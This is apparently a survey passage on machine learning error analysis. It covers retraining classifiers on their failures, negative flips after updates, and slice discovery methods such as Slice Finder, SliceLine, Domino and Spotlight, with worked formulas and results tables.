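*Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on relabelling and retraining but acknowledges its advantages. The method is quick to set up, takes little engineering, fits the way software teams respond to incidents and produces visible progress. At Facebook, for example, automatic corrections fixed 789 misread requests, about ten times as many as staff had fixed by hand in the previous three months. Chang and colleagues accept that the method may be enough when the possible errors are few enough to list, or when they have no common causes to address.

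*The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) presents evidence that errors recur in image classification among closely related classes, such as song sparrows and fox sparrows. In 94.2% of the wrong predictions on new images, the true class had already been mistaken for the same wrong class. The 100 most common confusions accounted for 45.5% of the errors. Retraining can therefore target recurring confusions, although one confusion can have several causes. A song sparrow may look like a fox sparrow because of its pose in one photograph and the lighting in another.

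### Finding missing classes with human descriptions

In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) tested the whole loop on confident errors. They used photographs of birds, zebras, trains, airplanes, giraffes and clocks from the public image collection COCO. They trained their first classifier on about 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains. It had no labels for the other three classes, so it misclassified every photograph from those classes. It labelled one airplane a bird with confidence 0.999.

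Each round starts with a fresh pool of about 1,000 photographs from all six classes. The method represents every photograph in two ways. The first is the set of features that the classifier uses. The second comes from captions by five people. A program extracts the nouns, merges synonyms and gives each noun a weight:

(mentions of the noun / mentions of all nouns for that photograph) × log(photographs in the pool / photographs whose captions include the noun)

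A noun therefore gets a high weight if several people used it for this photograph but it is uncommon in the rest of the pool.

For each prediction with confidence of at least 0.65, the method finds the 100 most similar photographs by the classifier's features and the 100 most similar by caption. It then measures how much the two lists agree, giving more weight to the top of the lists. For example, an airplane's nearest neighbours may be birds by the classifier's features but other airplanes by caption. The method adds the 100 photographs with the least agreement to the training set, using the most frequent noun as the label.

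Han and colleagues ran one version in which only photographs of the missing classes could be added, and another in which photographs of any of the six classes could be added. The first version assumes the developers already know which classes are missing.

| Classes eligible | Round | Overall accuracy | Error rate, original classes | Error rate, missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either version | 1 | 46% | 5.7% | 100% |
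| Missing classes only | 2 | 56% | 5.8% | 82% |
| Missing classes only | 5 | 83% | 7.2% | 26% |
| Missing classes only | 9 | 85% | 11.2% | 18% |
| All six | 5 | 61% | 5.2% | 74% |
| All six | 10 | 82% | 8.2% | 28% |
| All six | 19 | 84% | 11.7% | 20% |

Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 by round 5 when only missing classes were eligible, and to 0.82 by round 10 when all six were. It improved little after that. Most of the gain came from the first 100 or so photographs added for each missing class.

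The selection itself was at first little better than a random draw. With all six classes eligible, 55 of the first 100 photographs chosen came from the missing classes, which made up 51% of the pool.

The classifier became less confident in its wrong predictions before it corrected them. In round 1, errors on the missing classes had a median confidence of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for errors on the original classes. When only missing classes were eligible, this difference had disappeared by round 2, although the classifier still got 82% of the missing-class photographs wrong. A few labelled airplanes may be enough to move some of the classifier's confidence from "bird" to "airplane" without making "airplane" the top label. If the score for "bird" falls from 0.82 to 0.50 and the score for "airplane" rises to 0.40, the prediction is still wrong, but the low score is now a warning sign. Part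 of the fall is probably due to the classifier dividing its confidence among six labels instead of three.

Han and colleagues therefore suggest running a few rounds and then switching to uncertainty sampling, which can find these errors once the classifier's confidence in them has dropped.

### What the captions cost

With all six classes eligible, the iterative method found more confident errors than the bandit and coverage searches. But retraining on the coverage search's images produced better classifiers until about 500 images had been added, because that search spread its choices more evenly over the three missing classes. Beyond that, the iterative method did better.

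This comparison counts the images added to the training set, which greatly understates the human work. The method needs five captions for every photograph in each round's pool, including the 900 or so that it does not select. By round 5, four rounds of selection had added 400 training images and required up to 20,000 captions. By round 10, the totals were 900 images and up to 45,000 captions. Han and colleagues did not have to collect the captions because COCO already includes them.

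A developer who paid for the captions would hardly need the rest of the method, because the captions already supply the labels. Comparing the main noun in each caption with the classifier's prediction would reveal most errors directly. Paying one person to name the object in each of the 4,000 photographs would be even cheaper.

### What the loop leaves behind

The loop produces a better classifier and a larger training set, but it doesn't identify what was wrong. This hardly matters in Han and colleagues' experiment, because the new labels name the missing classes. It matters more for the white dogs, because their corrected label is just "dog" and doesn't describe their fur. A developer may therefore see the classifier improve on dogs without learning why.

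A failure that nobody has described is also hard to recognise if it returns. Linguists who used Facebook's system asked for a record of past fixes so they could see when a bug came back.

### How far a repair reaches

Sethi and colleagues compared two ways of correcting 1,207 misread requests. One added five copies of each exact request to the training data. The other turned requests into templates and filled in new details, so that "Please call mom" also produced "Please call dad". The model handled 5.5% of the original requests correctly before retraining, 95.8% after retraining with exact copies, and 70.6% after retraining with templates. The 95.8% mostly reflects memorization, because the model had trained on those same requests.

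On a random sample of real requests, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.4% with exact copies and to 95.0% with templates. The researchers had expected templates to generalise better, and they attribute the result to errors in the generated requests. Exact copies may also have worked well because people often ask a voice assistant for the same thing in the same words.

Testing on new examples is better, but it can still mislead if those examples are all failures of the same kind. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) retrained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They asked it yes-or-no questions, so it was in effect a two-label classifier. The questions came in pairs with opposite answers, such as whether a car was above or below a skateboard, and the model had to get both right. The training data combined ordinary examples with 12,000 pairs that the model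 had failed. Three other AI models had first filtered out failures with doubtful labels.

The retrained model correctly answered 82.8% of failed pairs on new images, up from 10.0%. But a simple classifier given only the text of the questions scored 73.2%, because the failed questions shared patterns of wording. On 747 pairs chosen without regard to whether the model had failed them, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 92.4%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, about 23% of which were failures, raised it to 92.0%. So most of the benefit came from training on this type of question, and selecting the failures added little.

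Retraining raised accuracy on spatial relations from 66.7% to 96.8%. Most of the gain remained when the questions were reworded, with the retrained model scoring 87.3% and the original 62.0%. The improvement did not carry over to every new set of photographs. On pictures of one object under another, the share for which the model answered both questions correctly fell from 84.5% to 26.4%. The retrained model could still choose the right caption for every one of those pictures, so retraining had changed how it answered the questions without removing its ability to tell the positions apart.

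Similar doubts arise about fixes to deployed systems. Chang and colleagues describe a driver-assistance system that was involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023 and hit child-sized dummies near a parked school bus in 2025. They argue that the developers had patched the fire truck case without addressing the wider problem of stopped public service vehicles with people nearby. This is plausible, but their only evidence for the patch is that they know of no further fire truck crashes.

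Waymo's driverless cars sometimes passed school buses with flashing lights after first slowing or stopping. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the company told the US road safety regulator in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The Board is investigating further incidents from January 2026. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo told The Independent that its performance had materially improved since the update. The update may not have involved retraining on the errors, but the question of whether a fix is adequate also applies to retraining.

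### What retraining can break

In Han and colleagues' experiment, the error rate on the original classes rose from 5.7% to more than 11%. Some increase was likely because a classifier with six labels can make more kinds of mistakes than one with three. Adding more photographs of the original classes did not prevent the increase.

A negative flip is an example that the old classifier got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when developers add classes. They trained a network on half of the 100 classes in a standard image collection, then trained a new one on all 100. The error rate on the original classes rose from 33.3% to 40.4%. About 14% of the test images from those classes were negative flips, while the new network corrected the old one's errors on about 7%.

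To reduce the damage, they add a constant k to the raw scores of the new classes during training. The loss for an image with true label y becomes

−log [exp(z_y + Δ_y) / sum over all labels j of exp(z_j + Δ_j)]

where z is the raw score and Δ is k for new classes and 0 for original ones. The original classes have to compete against this bonus during training, so the network learns to separate them by a wider margin. After training, the bonus is removed. The new network also learns to imitate two others, the old network and one trained normally on all the classes, with extra weight on the examples that each gets right. Together these changes cut negative flips to 9.3% and the error rate on the original classes to 34.3%, without raising the overall error rate.

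Retraining on errors can also damage a skill that it appears to repair. Qi and Wang's model correctly answered 88.9% of the previously failed negation pairs, but its accuracy on negation pairs chosen regardless of failure fell from 88.7% to 79.7%. The whole loss came from questions about objects that were not in the picture, which made up 6.1% of the negation examples in training. Accuracy on a task comparing two images also fell, from 74.3% to 49.6%, but training on the ordinary examples alone lowered it to 48.4%, so the errors did not cause that drop.

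Retraining does not always cause such damage. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for language model failures, reports that retraining on them left general performance stable. The benefit grew up to about 150–200 training examples and then fell slightly, perhaps because many of the failures were redundant. *SafeFix* (2025) suggests that the choice of examples also matters. One image classifier did badly on people with yellow hair, and adding generated images of them to its training data raised its accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Red hair was also rare in the data but was not a diagnosed failure, and adding images of people with red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points.

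Developers cannot easily predict which examples will flip from right to wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested ways to predict these flips in ordinary updates to language models. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' outputs helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task or every update. Developers who retrain on errors therefore also need to retest the classifier on labelled examples that the old version got right.

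## Grouping known errors into slices

Slice discovery methods search a labelled test set for groups of similar examples with a high error rate. They need each example's true label, predicted label, and features for comparing it with other examples, such as table columns or an embedding.

The members of a useful slice also share a property that a person can recognise. It is easy to find a group with a high error rate or one with a clear shared property, but harder to find a group with both. For example, a group of all the errors has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing else in common. Photographs of dogs share an obvious property, but the classifier may do well on most of them.

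### Searching the columns of a table

If each example is a row in a table, a slice can be a combination of column values, such as "male and aged 30–50". *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. The model is right about 13 of 16 applicants (81%), and all three errors are about men. Its accuracy is 67% for the nine men, 50% for the four men aged 30–50, and 50% for the four men of European ethnicity. Two men are in both of the smaller slices, and the model is wrong about one of them, so the slices partly describe the same errors.

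A larger table has too many combinations to check one by one. With 14 columns of ten values each, there are about 380 trillion possible slices, because a slice can fix each column to one of its ten values or leave it unspecified.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a program called Slice Finder that searches these combinations. It uses log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, so a confident error counts for more than a hesitant one. Slice Finder then compares each slice with all the examples outside it:

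effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

If both variances are 1, the effect size is the difference between the two averages. In one example, a classifier predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its average loss was lower for men (0.41) than for people in professional occupations (0.45). The effect size was larger for men (0.28 against 0.18) because Slice Finder compares men with women, whose average loss was 0.22.

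The developer sets a minimum effect size, and Slice Finder also applies a significance test with a correction for chance findings. It can search by training a decision tree to separate errors from correct predictions. The tree puts each example in only one slice, so the two overlapping loan slices could not both appear. Slice Finder can instead check all single conditions, then pairs, and so on, until it finds the number of slices the developer asked for.

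Slice Finder lists the slices with the fewest conditions first and, once a slice qualifies, does not report narrower slices inside it. This keeps the descriptions short, but *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) argues that it can hide the slices with the largest errors. For instance, if "men" qualifies, the developer will not learn that the classifier does far worse on men with doctorates.

### Trading size against error rate

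SliceLine ranks slices by a single score instead:

score = α × (slice error rate / average error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (total rows / slice rows − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The weight α determines how much each part counts. Suppose a classifier has an average error rate of 5% on 10,000 rows, and 20% on a slice of 500. The slice's error rate is 4 times the average, and the dataset is 20 times as large as the slice. With α at 0.95, the value in most of Sagadeeva and Boehm's experiments, the score is

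0.95 × (4 − 1) − 0.05 × (20 − 1) = 2.85 − 0.95 = 1.90

The table compares this slice with a smaller and a larger one from the same dataset.

| Slice | Errors in slice | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.90 | Score, α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rows, 60% wrong | 60 | 5.50 | 0.00 | −5.50 |
| 500 rows, 20% wrong | 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 2,000 rows, 10% wrong | 200 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

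Each value of α puts a different slice at the top, so a developer should try several.

SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero, which excludes some serious failures. Rearranging the formula shows that, at α = 0.95, a slice scores above zero only if its share of all the errors exceeds 0.053 plus 0.947 times its share of the data. SliceLine therefore can't report a failure mode that causes less than about 5% of the errors, however often the classifier fails on it. At α = 0.5, where Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two parts of the score as balanced, a slice would need to contain more than 100% of the errors to score above zero, so SliceLine would report nothing; the slice of 500 rows, for example, scores −8.

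Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices. Adding a condition to a slice never increases its number of rows or errors, so SliceLine can calculate the best score that any narrower slice could reach and skip all the narrower slices if that score is too low. It also skips slices below a minimum size, by default 1% of the rows or 32 rows, whichever is larger. On a cluster, it searched a dataset of 192 million rows for slices with up to six conditions in less than 45 minutes.

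### Finding the worst subgroup of every size

Slice finding is a special case of subgroup discovery, the search for parts of a dataset where some outcome is unusual. Here the outcome is whether the classifier was wrong. Most methods, such as SliceLine, combine a subgroup's size and unusualness into one score. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the most unusual subgroup at each minimum size, so the developer does not need to choose in advance how much weight to give size relative to unusualness.

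They assume that the data divides into regions, and that the outcome has the same distribution throughout each one. They prove that, for any minimum size, some best subgroup consists of whole regions plus part of at most one other. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 60% of one region of 100 rows, 30% of another of 400 rows, and very little of the rest. If the minimum size is 300, the best subgroup is the whole first region and 200 rows of the second, with an error rate of 40%.

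The two regions may be unrelated. One might contain night-time transactions and the other foreign-currency transactions, and no single combination of column values describes both. Methods that report only one combination at a time will therefore generally miss the best subgroup. However, the best subgroup can merge two failure modes, so someone looking for causes may learn more from the separate regions.

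Yang and colleagues also show that a single score can mislead when data is scarce. In a simulation, they compared an unusual subgroup with a larger, ordinary one. When the sample contained 30 members of the unusual subgroup, a size-weighted score ranked the ordinary one higher more than 20% of the time. Their method learns regions with a decision tree and combines them greedily, because finding the best combination is intractable. It had the best average rank on 19 datasets, but those tests used continuous outcomes rather than a classifier's right and wrong answers.

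The same kind of search can compare two versions of a classifier. Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the old version's loss from the new version's on each example, then looking for slices where the difference is large. This could show what the negative flips after retraining have in common. Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search directly for rules that describe where two populations differ, and their tests include comparisons of models' errors. Their method penalises a subgroup if the outcome within it still varies with other features, because those features might explain the difference.

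### Domino's mixture model

Images and text do not come with columns to group errors by. People can add columns, for example by recording whether each photograph of a room contains a chair, but this finds only failures related to the properties they recorded. Other methods use embeddings to decide which examples are similar.

Ordinary clustering of embeddings ignores the classifier's errors. One simple remedy is to add each example's loss to its embedding as an extra number, but Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, found that the hundreds of other numbers often drown it out. Domino uses a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of overlapping groups. Each group has a centre and a spread in the embedding, as well as its own mix of true labels and of predicted labels. The fitting procedure adjusts the groups to maximise

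sum over examples i of log [ sum over groups j of P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ ]

Here z_i is the embedding, y_i the true label and ŷ_i the prediction. Two examples are similar if they have nearby embeddings, the same true label and the same predicted label. The exponent γ sets how much the labels matter. If an example's true label has probability 0.9 in one group and 0.5 in another, this favours the first group by a factor of 1.8 when γ is 1, and by about 357 when γ is 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used. Raising γ makes a group more likely to consist mainly of errors, but its members may look less alike.

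Domino fits 25 groups and returns those with the largest difference between the proportions of true and predicted labels. If 90% of the images in a group are dogs but the classifier labels only 20% as dogs, the differences for "dog" and "cat" are 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4. This measure can miss a group in which half the images are dogs labelled as cats and half are cats labelled as dogs. The classifier is wrong on every image, but the proportions match, so the total is 0. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting each one from a single combination of true and predicted label. With two classes there are four combinations, so each gets about six groups. With ten classes there are 100 combinations, too many for 25 groups to cover.

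Domino also gives each slice a caption, for which it needs embeddings that place images and text in the same space.

### Spotlight's search for a high-loss region

In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) search for one bad region at a time instead of dividing the whole dataset into groups. They use the classifier's own last hidden layer as the embedding, so two examples are similar if the classifier represents them in nearly the same way. Each example gets a weight:

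weight = max(1 − τ × (distance from the centre)², 0)

An example at the centre of the region has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.75, and examples beyond the edge have 0. The search adjusts the centre and the width parameter τ to find the region with the highest weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a chosen minimum, because otherwise the region would shrink to the single worst example. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples in the region it has just found and searches again. An example at the centre has its loss reduced to zero, and one halfway to the edge keeps about a quarter of its loss.

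For a classifier that predicted the perceived gender of faces, the first three regions the search found contained faces in profile, young children, and shadowed or obscured faces. The next two contained Black faces in poor lighting and Asian faces. The search had no labels for these properties. On Amazon reviews, it found that a sentiment classifier trained on English consistently labelled Spanish reviews as negative. Reading the individual reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because nearly all of them had a star rating that contradicted the text.

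Spotlight's main setting is the minimum region size. d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, because smaller regions had no visible theme and larger ones were too broad. In a test set of 10,000 images, a 2% region has a total weight of 200, so a failure mode with 40 images would be mixed with many other images. Spotlight also cannot distinguish a dog labelled as a cat from a cat labelled as a dog if the loss is the same.

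Spotlight's results were less clear on two other datasets. On chest X-rays, it picked out images with the letter R at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to spot among the individual errors. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the regions it found showed little beyond the broad topics on which the model did worst.

### Turning failures into directions

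*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) trains a linear support vector machine for each class to predict the original classifier's mistakes. The support vector machine learns to separate the CLIP embeddings of images the classifier gets right from those of images it gets wrong. It gives each image the score w · z + b, where z is the embedding and w and b are fitted. A score of zero marks the boundary, and w points from typical errors to typical correct predictions. For example, w might point from white dogs to black dogs.

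The method ranks images along the direction instead of dividing them into groups. It treats images with similar scores as similar, even if they differ in every other way. To test it, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to label faces as old or young on data in which most old faces were male and most young faces were female. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as likely errors.

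The support vector machine's accuracy in predicting errors on held-out images measures how consistent those errors are. If it cannot predict them, they follow no simple pattern in the embedding. The accuracy rose when Jain and colleagues strengthened the link between age and gender in the training data.

They also created failures deliberately by removing most images of one animal or object from a broader class, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method identified the underrepresented type more consistently than low confidence did. Using the method to choose new training images improved accuracy on these types more than choosing by confidence or at random, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

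The method has few settings to tune apart from the embedding, but it finds only one direction per class. If a classifier fails on white dogs and also on dogs in cages, the direction may capture the more common problem or blend the two. The method also needs enough errors to learn from. On one standard image collection, the original classifier was 93% accurate, so Jain and colleagues trained a weaker one on a fifth of the data.

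### Grouping by influence from the training data

InfEmbed (2023) groups test examples by which training examples affect their predictions. The influence of a training example on a prediction is how much the loss would change if the classifier were retrained without that example. Retraining for every example would take too long, so InfEmbed estimates the change from gradients, which show how each example would change the classifier's parameters. It condenses these estimates into a short list of numbers for each test example, then runs k-means on the lists. K-means is a standard clustering algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest of k centres.

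White dogs misclassified as cats would probably end up in the same group, because the same training photographs of white cats contribute to all of those errors. A pale dog and a white rabbit misclassified for that reason might join the group, even if an image embedding places the two far apart. The developer can look at the most influential training images for a clue to the cause.

Grouping errors by the training examples that influenced them requires the training data and the classifier's parameters, so it does not work on a black box. The developer has to choose the number of clusters and how coarsely to approximate influence. Influence estimates can be poor for deep networks. Errors with similar influences may also have no visible property in common, so their cause may still be hard to put into words.

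Godfrey and colleagues describe related methods that slice the training data instead. In their example, a model predicts salaries from data that mistakenly records household income for federal employees, most of whom are men. The model therefore tends to predict higher salaries for men. Two such methods, FUME and GOPHER, estimate how much each slice of the training data contributes to this difference, so "male federal employees" would rank high. The developer can use the ranking to look for a cause in the data, but must already know that the predictions differ between men and women.

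### How many planted failures the methods find

The 1,235 classifiers that Eyuboglu and colleagues used to test Domino had planted failures of three kinds.

| Kind of failure | How the researchers planted it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | One type makes up only 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlation | The label correlates with another attribute, with a strength of 0.2–0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy labels | 1–30% of the labels for one type are wrong | 327 |

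Most of the classifiers (984) worked on photographs, while 221 worked on chest X-rays and 30 on recordings of brain activity. The researchers kept a classifier only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice.

In 2022, Domino found 36% of the planted slices, against at most 23% for earlier methods. Each discovered slice was scored by how many of its ten most typical members belonged to the planted slice. This scoring is lenient because a method can succeed by finding ten good examples from a slice of hundreds. But methods got no credit for finding other failure modes that the classifiers may have had.

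Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared ways of grouping the same embeddings. On photographs with planted slices that were rare or noisy, an average of 64% of the top ten examples in Domino's slices belonged to the planted slice, about twice the figure for the next-best method. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find.

However, sorting the images by true and predicted label worked better than Domino on correlations. A radiologist noticed the chest-drain failure by reviewing the errors, and a developer can likewise look through the missed cases before trying anything more complicated.

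In Jain and colleagues' test on old and young faces, their directions picked out old women and young men more reliably than Domino did, but the test involved a single planted correlation, the kind of failure for which Domino has the least advantage.

### Results on text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark for text classifiers and a method called Edisa. Edisa is a mixture model like Domino, but it replaces the true label with the difference between the true label and the predicted probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for one positive sentence and 0.55 for another. Domino treats the two errors as the same type, while Edisa records differences of 0.9 and 0.55 and so can group confident errors separately from less confident ones.

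One test was whether slices learned from labelled text could predict errors on new, unlabelled text. The table shows the share of flagged examples that the classifier got wrong, averaged over nine datasets, for classifiers built on three language models.

| Language model | Edisa | Domino | Lowest confidence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
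| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

On two of the three models, Domino did worse than picking the least confident predictions, and on the third it did no better. Its advantage on images evidently does not carry over to text automatically. But this test measures whether the flagged examples are errors, not whether they have anything in common.

In another test, closer to Eyuboglu and colleagues' planted slices, Hua and colleagues mixed misclassified sentences that shared a feature, such as a negation or a comparison, with other sentences. Edisa placed 59% of these target sentences in error slices, and Domino placed 54%. For both methods, only 19% of the sentences in those slices were targets. A method can therefore find most examples of a failure mode and still group them with many more unrelated ones. These percentages are not comparable with Domino's 36%, which counts whole slices.

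The results also depended heavily on tuning. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Edisa normally flagged 38 examples, 63% of which were errors. Without the step that shortens the embeddings to 128 numbers, it flagged one example, which the classifier had labeled correctly. Edisa also needed different settings for predicting errors than for explaining them. A developer with a new dataset has no planted failures to tune on, so the published scores may be higher than the methods achieve in practice.

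### Merged and split failure modes

A slice can contain errors with several causes, so fixing one cause can look like fixing the whole slice. Suppose a slice contains 100 white dogs, 50 of them misclassified, and 100 dogs in cages, 30 of them misclassified, for an error rate of 40%. If a developer adds white dogs to the training data and reduces their error rate to 10%, the slice's error rate falls to 20%, even though the error rate for dogs in cages is still 30%.

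The opposite problem occurs when one cause is split over several slices. White dogs might be divided into dogs on grass, dogs indoors and dogs in snow. Each slice may then be too small to pass a minimum size, or the developer may fix one and overlook the others. Splitting also inflates the number of failure modes a method appears to find. D'Eon and colleagues compared Spotlight with ordinary clustering and found that clustering tended to spread a high-loss region over several clusters. On three of four datasets, Spotlight's first region had a higher loss than any cluster. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher loss but contained fewer examples.

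Changing the number of groups cannot fully solve merging or splitting, because a lower number causes more merging, a higher number causes more splitting, and the best number may differ between failure modes. GEORGE, an earlier method, clusters each class separately, so it splits any failure that affects several classes. On the face classifier, each of GEORGE's worst clusters mixed different camera angles, lighting conditions and obstructions.

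Hua and colleagues scored slices on homogeneity, which is high if a slice contains mostly errors with the same linguistic feature, and completeness, which is high if most errors with that feature are in one slice. On the grammar dataset, Edisa scored 13% for homogeneity and 79% for completeness, compared with 8% and 74% for Domino. On comments that mention race, Domino scored higher, with 22% and 63% against Edisa's 17% and 36%. Sentences often have several features, which keeps homogeneity low even for a good slice, but the low scores still suggest that on text, slices more often merge different kinds of error than split one kind.

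### Failures that the embedding does not show

Like the search for confident errors, slice discovery depends on features that capture the relevant property. The classifier's own internal features are convenient but may be a poor choice. When Eyuboglu and colleagues compared them on photographs with embeddings from large pretrained models, the pretrained embeddings raised the share of correct examples in the top ten by nearly 15 percentage points. Jain and colleagues suggest one reason is that a network can memorise unusual training images. For example, it may have memorised a few images of old women and represent new ones quite differently.

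The gap was much smaller for correlations. A classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them internally, so its own features can separate patients with drains from those without. But it may represent little else. In an example from d'Eon and colleagues, a classifier identifies water birds and land birds by the background. Its features would mostly describe land and water, so Spotlight could hardly separate the birds by type.

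General-purpose embeddings also represent some kinds of images poorly. CLIP learned from photographs and captions on the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues expect it to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained new embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. On simulated classifiers, 77% of the top ten examples were correct with these embeddings, compared with 70% for the best embedding trained on images alone. This approach needs paired text that mentions the relevant property. Radiologists describe chest drains, but they may not mention how a scanner affects fine detail, which is the kind of variation that Halimi and colleagues found to matter.

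A developer can reduce the risk of overlooking a failure mode by running the search on both the classifier's own features and a pretrained embedding, since each can reveal failures that the other misses. If neither encodes the property the errors share, the errors will look scattered, as they would if they had no common cause. Finding no slices is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no failure modes.

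## Describing failures in words

Most grouping methods return a set of examples and leave the developer to work out what the examples have in common. A description in words, such as "dogs with white fur", saves that work.

A method can group the errors first and then look for words that fit each group. Or it can start with possible descriptions and measure the classifier's error rate on the inputs that match each one.

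### What makes a description usable

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, tested a classifier that sorts animal photographs into 17 classes. It correctly classified 86% of the ape photographs, but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". The table shows its accuracy on new ape photographs with some or all of these tags.

| Tags present | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
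| hang, branch, black | 41% |
| hang, branch | 56% |
| hang, black | 56% |
| branch, black | 55% |
| hang | 70% |
| branch | 69% |
| black | 73% |

"A black ape hanging from a branch" is a good description of this slice. "A black ape" also fits the photographs, but it is too broad. The classifier gets about 73% of black apes right, so a developer who used that description to collect more photographs would mostly get ones the classifier already handles.

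A usable description applies to the failures but not to most of the successes, and is specific enough for someone to tell whether a new input matches. Some published descriptions fall well short. Domino's captions for slices of misclassified foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale".

Rezaei and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar each description was to the images in its slice, how much that similarity varied, and how well the similarity separated those images from others of the same class. PRIME's descriptions did better than Domino's on all three measures. But the comparison images were a random sample from outside the slice, which could include images the classifier got wrong, so a high score does not show that a description separates failures from successes.

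### Finding words for a group of errors

Domino chooses a caption from a list of candidate sentences. Konforti and colleagues give its score for each sentence as

t · (m_slice − m_class)

where t is the sentence's embedding, m_slice is the average embedding of the images in the slice, and m_class is the average for the most common class in the slice. Without the subtraction, the best caption for a slice of white dogs might simply be "a photo of a dog".

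Bias-to-Text, the method in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), uses a captioning model to describe each image and extracts keywords from the captions. It then uses CLIP to score each keyword by how much more similar the keyword is to the misclassified images of a class than to the correctly classified ones. A high score for "illustration", for example, would suggest that the classifier has trouble with drawings. Bias-to-Text does not divide a class's errors into groups, so keywords for several failure modes can appear in the same list.

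In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) try to describe failures without true labels. They treat the model's low-confidence images as hard and its high-confidence images as easy, then cluster each set separately. For each hard cluster, they look for sentences that fit it better than they fit the nearest easy cluster. The two clusters should show similar scenes, so the differences between them may explain the difficulty.

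A sentence counted as pointing to a real weakness if the model's average performance on the images it fits was at least a fifth of a standard deviation below the overall average. The table compares the sentences closest to each hard cluster with those whose similarity to the hard and easy clusters differed most. The first three datasets test a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, and ImageNet tests an image classifier.

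| Dataset | Images in the cluster that the sentence fits: closest / contrasted | Sentences that point to a real weakness: closest / contrasted |
|---|---|---|
| WildDash 2 (difficult driving conditions) | 83% / 64% | 40% / 71% |
| India Driving Dataset | 72% / 37% | 2% / 22% |
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | 92% / 45% | 44% / 31% |
| ImageNet | 41% / 28% | 24% / 17% |

The sentences closest to a cluster always fitted more of its images than those chosen by contrasting it with nearby easy clusters, but on the Indian roads they almost never pointed to a weakness. Contrasting helped find weaknesses there and on WildDash 2, but gave worse results on ACDC and ImageNet. On ACDC, the model did worse at night, but the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes, so contrasting removed "taken at night" and favoured sentences about fog and rain. These fitted many of the images, but fog and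 rain did not lower performance enough to count as weaknesses. On ImageNet, the model confused acoustic guitars with electric guitars and banjos, which CLIP has trouble telling apart.

Using confidence to find the hard images also makes the method badly suited to confident errors, because a white dog that the classifier confidently labels as a cat counts as easy. When Csurka and colleagues used true labels on ACDC instead, the contrasted sentences pointed to a real weakness 71% of the time, up from 31%, and "taken at night" reappeared.

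The method is also limited to sentences that someone has supplied, 148 of them for the street scenes. Csurka and colleagues acknowledge that such a list may omit unexpected causes, a serious limitation when the aim is to find failures nobody anticipated. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) avoids a fixed list. It gives a collage of each cluster to a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text as input) and asks for five words in order of importance. Before clustering, the paper subtracts each class's average embedding, so the clusters depend less on the main object and more on its surroundings.

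### Using the words in medical reports

Hospital images often come with text that describes them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* groups chest X-rays with Domino's mixture model, using embeddings of the image, the radiologist's report and the recorded metadata. It then looks for words that are more common in the reports and metadata of a failing slice than in those of correctly classified X-rays of the same class:

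score of a word = average weight in the failing slice − average weight in the correct cases

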